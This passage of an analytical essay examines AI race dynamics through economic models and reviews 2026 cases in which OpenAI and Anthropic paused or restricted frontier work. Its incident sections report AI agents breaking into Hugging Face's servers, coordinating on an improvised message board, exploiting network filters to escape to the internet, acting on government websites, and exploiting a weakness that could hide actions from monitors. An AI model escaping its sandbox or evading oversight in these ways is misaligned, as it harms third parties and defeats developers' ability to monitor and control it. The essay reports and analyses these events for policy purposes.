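The left side of the condition is the danger that racing creates, and the right side is the growth in profit that the firms give up by pacing. If the hazard rises as the firms get further above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same amount. The condition then has the same form, but patience matters, because an impatient firm gives little weight to the greater dangers it will meet later.

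There is also a higher cut-off, (1 − *g*)α. If the effective hazard is above it, a firm slightly ahead of a rival prefers to slow down for a while, even if the rival will race whatever happens. Slowing to the safe speed lets the leader avoid the hazard for as long as it stays ahead, but reduces the growth of its own profit by (1 − *g*)α. The rival's progress is the same either way, so β does not affect the leader's choice.

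### What the cut-offs mean for two firms

This example uses invented figures of α = 0.5, β = 0.3, *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.3, all per year. With these values, a year of racing raises a firm's own profit by about 65%, and a year of racing by its rival lowers that profit by about 26%. The cut-offs are then 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which correspond to about a 10% and a 22% chance of disaster within a year. The example assumes for now that each firm can see the other's progress as it happens.

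When the hazard is below 0.10, racing is stable, but lasting pacing from level positions isn't. At a hazard of 0.05, for example, racing is worth 6.7 and pacing 5. Both firms earn more by racing together, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma. Neither would want to sign an agreement to pace, even one with perfect enforcement, though everyone else might badly want them to.

Between the cut-offs, both racing and pacing are stable. At a hazard of 0.15, pacing is still worth 5 but racing is worth only 4. Each firm would prefer to pace if it expected the other to do so, which makes this an assurance game. A firm that wrongly expects its rival to pace may lose little. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead slows down and lets its rival catch up, but the rival keeps racing. The leader ends up only about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start, but that is enough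 to make it race.

Above 0.25, only pacing is stable, because a firm that gets ahead will slow down no matter what its rival does. The danger alone is enough to stop the race, so an agreement would add little.

Frontier developers may well be above the safety threshold already. If so, pacing has to begin with a pause while safety research catches up, and existing AI systems remain dangerous during that pause. In this model, at a hazard of 0.15, two evenly matched firms would pause together for up to about a year. If safety research needed longer, both would do better to race. At a hazard of 0.20, they would wait for up to 19 months. A shutdown could remove the danger from existing systems, but firms in the model cannot withdraw a capability they have built.

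Both cut-offs fall as safety research speeds up. If *g* were lower, at 0.1, they would be 0.18 and 0.45 instead of 0.10 and 0.25. In these terms, Amodei's case for slowing down now rather than in 2023 is that *g* has risen. If he's right, developers might now accept an agreement at a level of danger at which they would have kept racing three years ago.

Commercial rewards favour racing, and the invented figures are modest for this industry. The cost estimates for a pause assumed that Anthropic's revenue would otherwise grow by 20% a quarter. If two racing firms could both sustain that rate of profit growth, and safety research still moved at half speed, the chance of disaster would have to exceed about 31% a year before they preferred to pace. That threshold is too high, since much of Anthropic's growth comes from wider adoption of AI and no company's profits can grow that fast for long.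 But it shows how hard it is for the danger to outweigh the rewards of racing when profits are growing quickly.

### Hidden progress

Developers often use a model internally for some time before releasing it, so a rival may not know how far ahead they are. Fudenberg and Koh therefore also let each firm hide its progress for a fixed lag, *L*. A new model earns money and creates danger only when the firm deploys it, which is when the rival finds out about it. A firm that cheats on an agreement to pace can race for the whole lag before its rival reacts. By then it has built a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which it keeps even if the rival starts racing too.

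With the same figures and a hazard of 0.15, cheating from the start is worth 10 − 6*e*^(−0.1*L*), where *L* is the lag in years, and keeping the agreement is worth 5. Cheating is therefore the better choice if the lag is longer than about 1.8 years. The table gives this limit for other hazard levels.

| Hazard per year | Chance of disaster within a year of racing | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
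|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 6.7 | 5 | None |
| 0.15 | 14% | 4.0 | 5 | 1.8 years |
| 0.20 | 18% | 3.3 | 5 | 4.6 years |
| 0.30 | 26% | 2.5 | 5 | Any |

When the shared danger is below 0.10, no agreement to pace can last, however quickly the firms learn of each other's progress. From 0.10 up to 0.25, an agreement can last if the delay in learning of a rival's progress is short enough, and the permitted delay gets longer as the danger increases. From 0.25 upwards, the delay doesn't matter, because the danger a firm would create for itself by cheating would outweigh the extra profit even if its rival never found out.

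But hidden progress also makes racing harder to rule out, so great danger makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it. A hazard above 0.25 rules out a race when firms can see each other's progress. When they can't, joint racing remains stable at every level of danger, in the sense that neither firm gains by changing its plan while the other's stays the same. This is a weaker test of stability than the one Fudenberg and Koh use for visible progress, which also requires each firm's plan to make sense after any surprise. Racing passes the weaker test because a firm that is level with a racing rival can't reduce the danger by slowing down, since the rival will advance the frontier anyway.

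A limit of 1.8 years looks generous, since developers rarely keep a finished model to themselves for more than a few months. But if AI research accelerated so much that a year's profit growth, safety progress and danger fitted into a month, the limit would shrink to 1.8 months. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance through embedded evaluators.

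### Who stops first

Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, in *Racing to Ruin*, represents something closer to a permanent halt than to pacing. A firm that stops can't start again, and the danger disappears once both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race always ends at a bounded level of capability, provided that racing eventually becomes dangerous enough to outweigh the profits. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, both may race until a disaster occurs, because the first to stop falls behind and remains in danger until the other notices.

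Faster news solves that problem but creates another, because each firm would prefer to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. While they wait, both go further than either would like, by an amount roughly proportional to the time it takes to detect a stop.

This result is awkward for conditional offers like Anthropic's, because if every developer makes one and waits for proof before acting, nobody stops first. A common start date for the pause would avoid this, but only if developers trust each other enough to keep to it. When firms doubt that a rival would ever stop, somewhat faster detection can even undermine a simultaneous stop, because a firm loses less by waiting for confirmation. Only much faster detection fixes this, by making it safe to stop first. If the doubt is strong enough, every equilibrium in the model ends in disaster.

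### Three labs competing for a prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reaches a gloomier conclusion about whether shared danger can stop a race. Its model uses the same equations for compute and capability as the single-lab model described under costs, but three identical labs compete. Each lab decides once what share of its compute to use for capability research during the takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses the top human experts. Safety again gets 5%, and customers get the rest.

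When the labs race, each spends 50% of its compute on capability research. They get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan compares this with a rule that sets the same research share for all three labs, at the level that maximises their joint payoff. Under this rule, the share falls to 0.06%, the takeoff period lasts 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 5.8%. This amounts to a near-total pause at first, but the labs still get the research done eventually because compute has grown almost 3,000-fold by month 69.

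One reason the labs go so much faster on their own is the contest between them. A single lab will win half of the industry's value, and the labs share the other half equally. Each month of head start improves a lab's odds against a rival by about 8%. A lab a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one third if all three were level. For a lab level with its rivals, arriving one month earlier raises its expected payoff by 2.5% through better odds, and by another 0.25% because it gets the money sooner.

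The other force is what Gan calls the hazard externality. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three, but a lab deciding whether to speed up counts only the threat to its own stake, a third of the total. It therefore keeps speeding up until the harm to the industry from saving one more month reaches 8.25%, three times the lab's private gain of 2.75%. Under a common rule, all the labs arrive earlier together and nobody's odds improve, so the industry weighs the full harm against a gain of only 0.25%.

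Gan can switch off either force in the model. The second column below shows how much an extra month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard for the labs to accept it. A value of 1% means a reduction of 0.01. A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39.

| Forces at work | Reduction in hazard needed to accept a month's delay | Compute spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
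|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 8.25% | 50% | 75% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 5.8% |

The gap between racing and the common rule is 69 percentage points, and the contest's share of it depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 63 points, or 91% of the gap. Removing the hazard externality first closes 42 points, which leaves 27, or 39%, for the contest. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the harm it does will pursue any private gain three times as hard, including a better chance of the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for about 65% of the gap. It would be wrong to quote the 91% alone, because it applies only when the contest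 is removed first.

Most of the benefit also depends on a very long delay. If the common rule may delay the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months, the labs do best by spending 7.7% of their compute on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is still 47%. Anthropic's current delay and the waits that Amodei wants the law to impose are far shorter than that.

Spending more on safety is a poor substitute for a limit on speed. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25%, the racing labs respond by moving 75% of their compute into capability research, and the danger falls only to about 54%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the danger falls to 4.1%.

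In principle, labs could also slow down without a rule if they all published every capability finding immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and because they would all have the same capabilities, each would face the full danger that its own research added. Gan treats this as an ideal case. In practice, labs publish late and keep some of their research private, and foreign rivals read what they publish.

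### What one lab achieves alone

If a single lab in Gan's model cuts its research share to 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. Milder restraint by one lab achieves a similar fraction of the joint reduction. If one lab cuts its share to 10%, the chance of catastrophe falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three do the same.

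In June, Anthropic made roughly this point about a lab pausing alone, but 27% is well above zero. Reducing the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points would be an enormous benefit to the public, but the lab that pauses would give up most of its chance of winning the prize.

Another recent model gives more reason to hope that leading by example can work. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide their resources between speed and safety. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the researchers find that if one firm convincingly commits to caution, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave everyone better off. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is large compared with what each lab is worth without it, and by speeding up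 if the prize is comparatively small. Gan's main case lies exactly on the boundary between these cases, so rivals do not respond to a small change.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also explain why companies might keep building even if they believe their own warnings, which critics often doubt. When enough firms compete, each will race even if reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for it. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so, as Dziuda told UChicago News, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." Such a firm would be eager to sign an agreement that stopped everyone.

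### When information makes a race worse

Fudenberg and Koh's case for openness conflicts with one of the first formal models of an AI race, described in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In this model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and some maximum μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise ends in disaster. The teams also differ from the firms above in how much they mind losing, measured by their enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 is as happy with a rival's success as with its own, while a team with an enmity of 1 regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

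Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and μ is 1. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If all capabilities are public, the chance is 67%. With five teams, it is 80% when capabilities are unknown and 83% when they are public. Halving the enmity between two teams lowers the chance of disaster to zero if capabilities are unknown, but only to 42% if they are public.

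Information does harm here because a leader that can see a close rival behind it will cut safety to stay ahead. The teams choose only once and have no agreement, so they can't use what they learn to catch cheating. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the firms can respond to each other over time, and openness helps because it lets them respond sooner. Both effects could occur in a real agreement. Confirming that a rival has kept to its limit would reassure a developer, but learning that the rival is two months from taking the lead might alarm it, especially if the agreement looked likely to collapse.

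Armstrong and colleagues' results suggest that the teams with the most enmity toward each other would most need an agreement, although their model does not include one. Teams that hardly mind losing to each other take few risks even without one. President Trump's remark that the AI race would probably have no second place describes something close to the maximum enmity, the level at which teams take the most risk.

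### Signing and keeping

The labs in Gan's model would be very willing to sign. In the main case, Gan's formulas give each lab an expected payoff about 3.3 times as high under the common rule as in a race. But each lab would also have a strong incentive to cheat. Suppose two labs keep to the agreed 0.06% of compute for capability research while the third secretly spends 5%. The third lab's chance of winning the prize rises from one third to about 88%, the chance of catastrophe rises from 5.8% to about 19%, and the lab's expected payoff increases by about 71%. So even when racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, the labs still face a prisoner's dilemma, and a lab's signature alone would give the others very little assurance that it would comply.

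In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, firms keep their agreement when the danger is moderate and progress is visible, mainly because they can react. A firm that sees its rival racing will race too, which removes most of what the rival hoped to gain. In Gan's model, labs fix their research shares at the start, so a lab that cheats keeps its advantage to the end. In practice, a lab that took a three-year lead, as the cheating lab does in Gan's example, would surely provoke a response long before the end. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds monitoring and responses for an agreement between two countries.

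The models also differ in where the danger comes from. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it depends only on the most capable firm, so a firm that races ahead alone creates all of the danger that threatens its own profits. In Gan's model, every lab adds its own danger, so a lab that cheats creates only part of the total. The incidents so far fit Gan's assumption better, because AI models have escaped their limits at more than one developer. But if the worst dangers come only from the most capable systems, Fudenberg and Koh's model fits better, and developers have more reason to restrain themselves.

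Both models leave out some of the costs of a pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can stop and restart for free and have no data centres to pay for in the meantime, while Gan's leaves out revenue during the takeoff period. On the other hand, both models assume that firms care only about profit. Executives who also care about their own lives or other people's would slow down at a lower level of danger.

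Both models also depend on AI becoming safer over time. Fudenberg and Koh's threshold rises whatever the firms do. In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the later hazard by almost two thirds. Without that learning, slower research would only prolong the danger, so the racing labs would not slow down at all, and a common rule would not slow them either.

### How dangerous the developers think it is

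Gan took the 75% from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August. The group was highly uncertain about how fast AI would advance and how hard it would be to align, and gave its figures "for the sake of example". It assumed an 18-month takeoff period, three companies, and a 75% chance that AI would irreversibly take over if development went at full speed. It supposed that the chance could fall to about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. These figures are all assumptions. The 50% research share in Gan's race is also an assumption, because Gan chose how strongly a head start improves a lab's odds so that racing labs would spend exactly that much. The model adds only the 69 months and the division of the blame.

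Gan treats 75% as the top of a range and repeats the calculation with 25%. The common rule then lowers the danger to 3.8%, and the contest's average share of the gap falls from 65% to 44%. The labs also have less to gain from an agreement, since their expected payoff under the rule is only about 1.2 times their payoff from racing. If the danger at full speed is below about 12%, the model is no longer consistent with racing labs limiting themselves to 50%, because each would want to go faster even without a prize.

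These estimates can also be compared with the earlier cut-offs of 0.10 and 0.25. If the risk is spread evenly over 18 months, a 75% chance of catastrophe is a hazard of about 0.92 a year, far above the upper cut-off. A 25% chance is about 0.19, between the two, and a 10% chance is about 0.07, below both. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10%. The cut-offs came from invented profit figures and would change with different ones, but respectable estimates of the danger vary enough to fall above, between and below them.

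Both models assume that every firm knows the danger and agrees on it, but even the signers of the July statement disagreed about whether stopping would be wise. The AI Futures Project thought companies might be able to reduce risk step by step once they all trusted the same risk assessments, but warned that such an arrangement would be very fragile because any one company could leave and set the others racing again. On the figures above, a developer that puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% would refuse an agreement that a developer at 25% would sign and keep. Better verification would not change the mind of the developer at 10%, because it would expect to earn more by racing even if it were certain that everyone else would stop.

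## When developers have actually stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic have each halted work at some disadvantage to themselves, although no agreement with their rivals required it. These cases are the best available evidence of what makes a developer stop and how it decides to start again. They can't show whether either company would keep a promise to stop if others did, because neither waited for anyone else to stop.

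### OpenAI's halt after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran these tests with fewer safeguards than it applies to its products. Most of the agents responsible ran on one research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

OpenAI missed earlier chances to stop the tests. According to its paper *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents were reaching the internet. The leaders who dealt with an outage in early July did not know how significant these findings were. Engineers rebuilt the affected software, which happened to wipe the message board, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had a new board, and on 11 July they were running code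 on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July and connected them with the break-in on 20 July.

OpenAI then stopped running frontier models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and resumed each kind of work once it judged it safe. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this later stage of training, a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold on 26 August. Smaller training runs, other research and customer products continued, and OpenAI stressed that it had not paused all research or training.

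OpenAI also deactivated the research model behind the break-in, encrypted it and closed it to researchers, according to IT-Administrator's *Nach KI-Ausbrüchen*. The company lost no sales by doing this, and it could presumably reverse the decision because it kept the weights.

OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the new security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no total. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the compute for investigating the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. In 2025, OpenAI spent $15 million about every four hours. The research delays probably cost much more than the investigation. The new monitoring may also cost much more, as it adds roughly 20% to the compute needed to run the models it covers.

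Outsiders could check very little of this. The security firm CrowdStrike reviewed OpenAI's findings, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour, but their job was to explain the break-in, not to confirm that training had stopped. OpenAI didn't answer questions about when the two weeks had begun, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*. Fortune (2026) reported that evidence emerged in early September that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page, an incident the company had failed to disclose.

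### Astra and the written rule

On 7 August OpenAI slowed development of another model, Astra, which had played no part in the break-in. After a test, the company could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, a level at which its Preparedness Framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI also told the White House it planned to delay the release. Eleven days later, many Astra workloads were still paused while OpenAI moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety research.

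This is the clearest case of a frontier developer obeying a written rule to slow down. It is evidence that companies don't always drop such rules when they become burdensome, since OpenAI followed this one less than six months after Anthropic removed its own pause clause. But OpenAI acted within three weeks of disclosing its role in the break-in, so it is hard to know whether the test result alone would have made it slow down. The company insisted that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, so the rule may not survive in its present form.

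OpenAI has since repeated that it will slow or stop work on any system it cannot sufficiently safeguard. As with Amodei's promise to stop, only the company itself judges when the commitment applies. OpenAI has also released the model as GPT-6 Astra, which it describes in the system card as better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

### OpenAI's halt in September

On 20 September an OpenAI research model that was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog exploited a weakness in the company's network filters to consult an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and an employee began reviewing it three minutes later. But an automatic stop failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026). Under OpenAI's August rules, staff who receive one of the most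 serious alerts should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this was such an alert, the run should have been paused about two hours earlier.

OpenAI halted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, though it is unclear when the pause began. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) dates the decision to 25 September, hours after the company disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. But in a statement quoted in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI dated the restart to 1 October, which would put the start of the pause on 20 September, the day of the escape. OpenAI therefore probably stopped training five days before it told the public.

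Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed them. It reported finding no escape route that agents could easily use without being detected by its monitors. This is a better reason to restart than reaching a fixed date, but OpenAI designed the test, ran it and judged the result good enough.

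On 22 October METR and Redwood reported other weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards. The two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

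The September escape also casts doubt on how effective the earlier halt was. OpenAI had spent August strengthening the isolation of its research systems, but a model still escaped a few weeks later. Two weeks may have been too short, although no length of pause would guarantee that engineers found every flaw.

### Anthropic's response

Anthropic did not join OpenAI's August halt. It argued that its guardrails prevented behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Yet it had already found evidence that its models had breached real systems during evaluations.

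In October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This step was much narrower than OpenAI's because Anthropic could still train models and test them offline.

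Anthropic's response in August comes closer than any other recorded case to a developer considering a pause and rejecting it. It is also a rare example of how one developer reacts when another stops. But it is a poor test of Anthropic's June offer, because OpenAI had stopped alone and no outsider could confirm that it had.

### Holding back Mythos Preview

Anthropic showed more restraint with Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026 (aicentral, *Grounded*) that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It limited access to a small group of companies and research partners through Project Glasswing, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Pulls Back Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Models* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a wider release. Mythos had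 surfaced 23,019 issues, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity, according to InfoQ (2026).

Anthropic decided this because of what the model could do, not because someone had already used it in an attack. The delay lasted less than three months, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. This version passes sensitive requests to an older model, and access to Mythos itself stayed restricted. Anthropic gave up some sales in the meantime but kept developing the technology, and offering an exclusive tool to large partners may have been good for business.

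OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025, when it indefinitely postponed an open-weight model for more safety tests because it could not recall the weights once they were released. According to Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch*, Moonshot released a strong open model the same day, so OpenAI accepted the delay even as a competitor moved ahead. OpenAI released its model the following month.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

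On 12 June, when Fable 5 had been available for three days, Anthropic received a US export-control order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

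Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, although the government had not ordered it to cut off American users. It did so because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

*White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the trigger was a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, that Amazon had found. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. It complied, but warned that applying this standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments", according to *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026).

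The government also wanted the halt to be short. InfoQ quotes Sacks as writing that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable to general release as soon as possible. On 26 June the government let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, but Gold noted that neither side had detailed what Anthropic changed in Fable. Outsiders therefore couldn't judge whether it was safe to end the halt, although they could see exactly when it began and ended.

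The case shows that a developer can withdraw a model from every customer almost at once if it still controls the weights. It is weak evidence of what a company would accept voluntarily, since Anthropic objected and worked to restore access quickly. It is also a poor guide to the cost of a shutdown, because customers had only three days to start relying on Fable 5 and Anthropic still made an operating profit that quarter. Withdrawing a model that earned half the company's revenue would be much harder.

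The government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI delayed the full launch and gave access to a small group of vetted partners. Altman thought extensive safety testing was reasonable but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

### How the cases compare

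The table also includes Anthropic's current delay to pre-training.

| Case | Trigger | What stopped | How long | Who decided | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | Need for more safety tests | Release | About a month | OpenAI | OpenAI's own judgement |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Ability to exploit software flaws | General release | Under three months | Anthropic | A version with new safeguards |
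| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | A jailbreak | All customer access | Under three weeks for Fable 5 | US government | Security commitments by Anthropic |
| OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Hugging Face break-in | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks; longer for the largest planned run | OpenAI | OpenAI's own judgement |
| Astra, August 2026 | A test result | Work that did not meet stricter security rules | Varied by workload | OpenAI | Move to more secure systems |
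| OpenAI, September 2026 | A model's escape to the internet | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | OpenAI | Fixes and OpenAI's own tests |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Claude's actions on real websites | Live internet access in internal evaluations | Unclear | Anthropic | Unclear |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Need for better security | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic | Due to end in January if Anthropic is satisfied |

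OpenAI's two general pauses in reinforcement learning lasted 25 days in total, whereas the 2023 open letter asked for at least six months. A developer can stop for two weeks with little risk of falling behind competitors, so a company that accepts a pause of that length might still refuse a six-month one.

The halts were short and narrow. No developer stopped all its training or withdrew a product that customers had long relied on. Only Anthropic has reported delaying pre-training.

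Developers have sometimes acted before a model caused any known harm. OpenAI held back its open-weight model and slowed Astra, and Anthropic held back Mythos Preview. But each of these measures only delayed a release or restricted work on a particular model. OpenAI halted reinforcement learning across its latest models only after agents had escaped.

Anyone could confirm the restrictions on release by trying to use the models. No outsider is known to have confirmed that OpenAI's training had stopped, and a joint pause would require such confirmation.

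The list probably makes developers look more cautious than they are, because companies announce the delays they make and seldom mention those they reject. Reuters reported that OpenAI had greatly sped up its vetting of new models in recent years as competition intensified, which suggests that it skipped some delays it would once have accepted. The public learned of OpenAI's decision to restart testing after the July outage only because the break-in that followed led to an investigation.

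## Who could order a pause, and who could end it

Developers started and ended nearly all the halts so far. In a joint pause, they would have to share those decisions or give them up. Who makes the decisions may matter more to a developer than the planned length of the pause, because no agreement can cover every case in advance. For example, a company that has stopped training larger models might find a way to make an existing one far more capable, and someone would then have to decide whether the company may go ahead.

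*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), by the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, analyses this problem by distinguishing the specific rights that a contract spells out from residual rights of control, which cover everything else. Whoever holds the residual rights can exploit gaps in the contract. The other side expects this, so it invests less in the relationship from the start or stays out.

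Some partly invented figures show how a developer could refuse a pause because a regulator decides when it ends. By the earlier estimate, a six-month joint pause would cost Anthropic about $16 billion. Suppose the reduction in danger is worth $25 billion to the company. If Anthropic can end the pause after six months, it comes out $9 billion ahead. Now suppose a regulator decides, and there is a probability *q* that it extends the pause to two years, which would cost Anthropic $60 billion in total and bring it no further benefit. The expected cost is then 16 + 44*q* billion dollars, so Anthropic should refuse if *q* is above about 20%.

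Anthropic would find a pause easier to accept if it could leave whenever it liked. But its promise would then give rivals little assurance, and they would have less reason to stop. An outside adjudicator could solve this problem, but only if developers trusted it to be competent and fair.

### Inside the companies

On paper, OpenAI has the strongest internal check. When it restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the directors of the company that runs the business. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures, up to halting a model's release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's authority over training is less explicit. OpenAI also agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that the company's directors would consider only its mission,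 not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security.

A board with the legal power to order a pause may not be able to sustain one. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. A board that ordered a long pause against the wishes of its chief executive, staff and investors could face a similar revolt.

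Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can't order a pause, but it could replace directors who refused one. Under the arrangement Anthropic described in 2023, the trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, elect a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority. Sufficiently large majorities of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without its consent. If that rule still applies and counts ordinary votes, no such majority is possible without the founders, who control 50.1%, so the Trust's independence depends partly on the people it is supposed to check.

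Google DeepMind can't decide on a long pause alone, because it is part of Google, whose parent company is Alphabet. DeepMind spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, but Google ended those talks in 2021. Demis Hassabis said he would "advocate" a pause if all competitors joined, but he would have to persuade his superiors. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, as the signatory of the White House accord. Above him, Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half of Alphabet's votes through shares that carry ten votes each.

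Elon Musk controls the decision at SpaceX. Before the merger with xAI, he held about 42% of SpaceX's equity and 79% of its votes. xAI began as a public-benefit corporation in Nevada but had dropped that status by May 2024. Musk could probably order a pause faster than any other head of a frontier developer, and nobody inside the company could stop him from ending it.

### What directors may give up for safety

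Directors have more freedom to put safety ahead of profit than the companies' critics often assume. In an ordinary Delaware corporation such as Alphabet, courts defer to a board that makes an informed decision in good faith and without a conflict of interest. A board that paused training to avoid a disaster or a wave of lawsuits would have an obvious business reason. Its legal position would be weaker if it dismissed shareholders' interests altogether. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court ruled against directors of the classified-advertising site Craigslist who had defended an anti-takeover measure as protecting the site's public-service culture.

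The law can also push directors towards caution. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), after customers of an ice cream maker died of listeria, Delaware's supreme court let a shareholder sue the company's directors for failing to set up any board-level system to monitor food safety. Directors of an AI company who ignored alarming test results might face a similar suit, but their duty is to oversee the danger, not necessarily to pause.

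OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware public-benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. Directors can therefore sacrifice a good deal of profit for safety, but the law rarely requires them to, and members of the public can't sue to make them. OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general is stricter on this point than the statute.

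A public listing makes it easier for shareholders to challenge how the board balances their interests against the public benefit. In an unlisted public-benefit corporation, only investors who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue. In a listed one, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%. At Anthropic's valuation of about $2 trillion, 2% would be $40 billion, so the listing made it possible for far more shareholders to sue. A suit against a carefully documented pause would probably fail. Shareholders could also sue the board for neglecting the public benefit by racing.

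### Anthropic's changing proposals for a government halt

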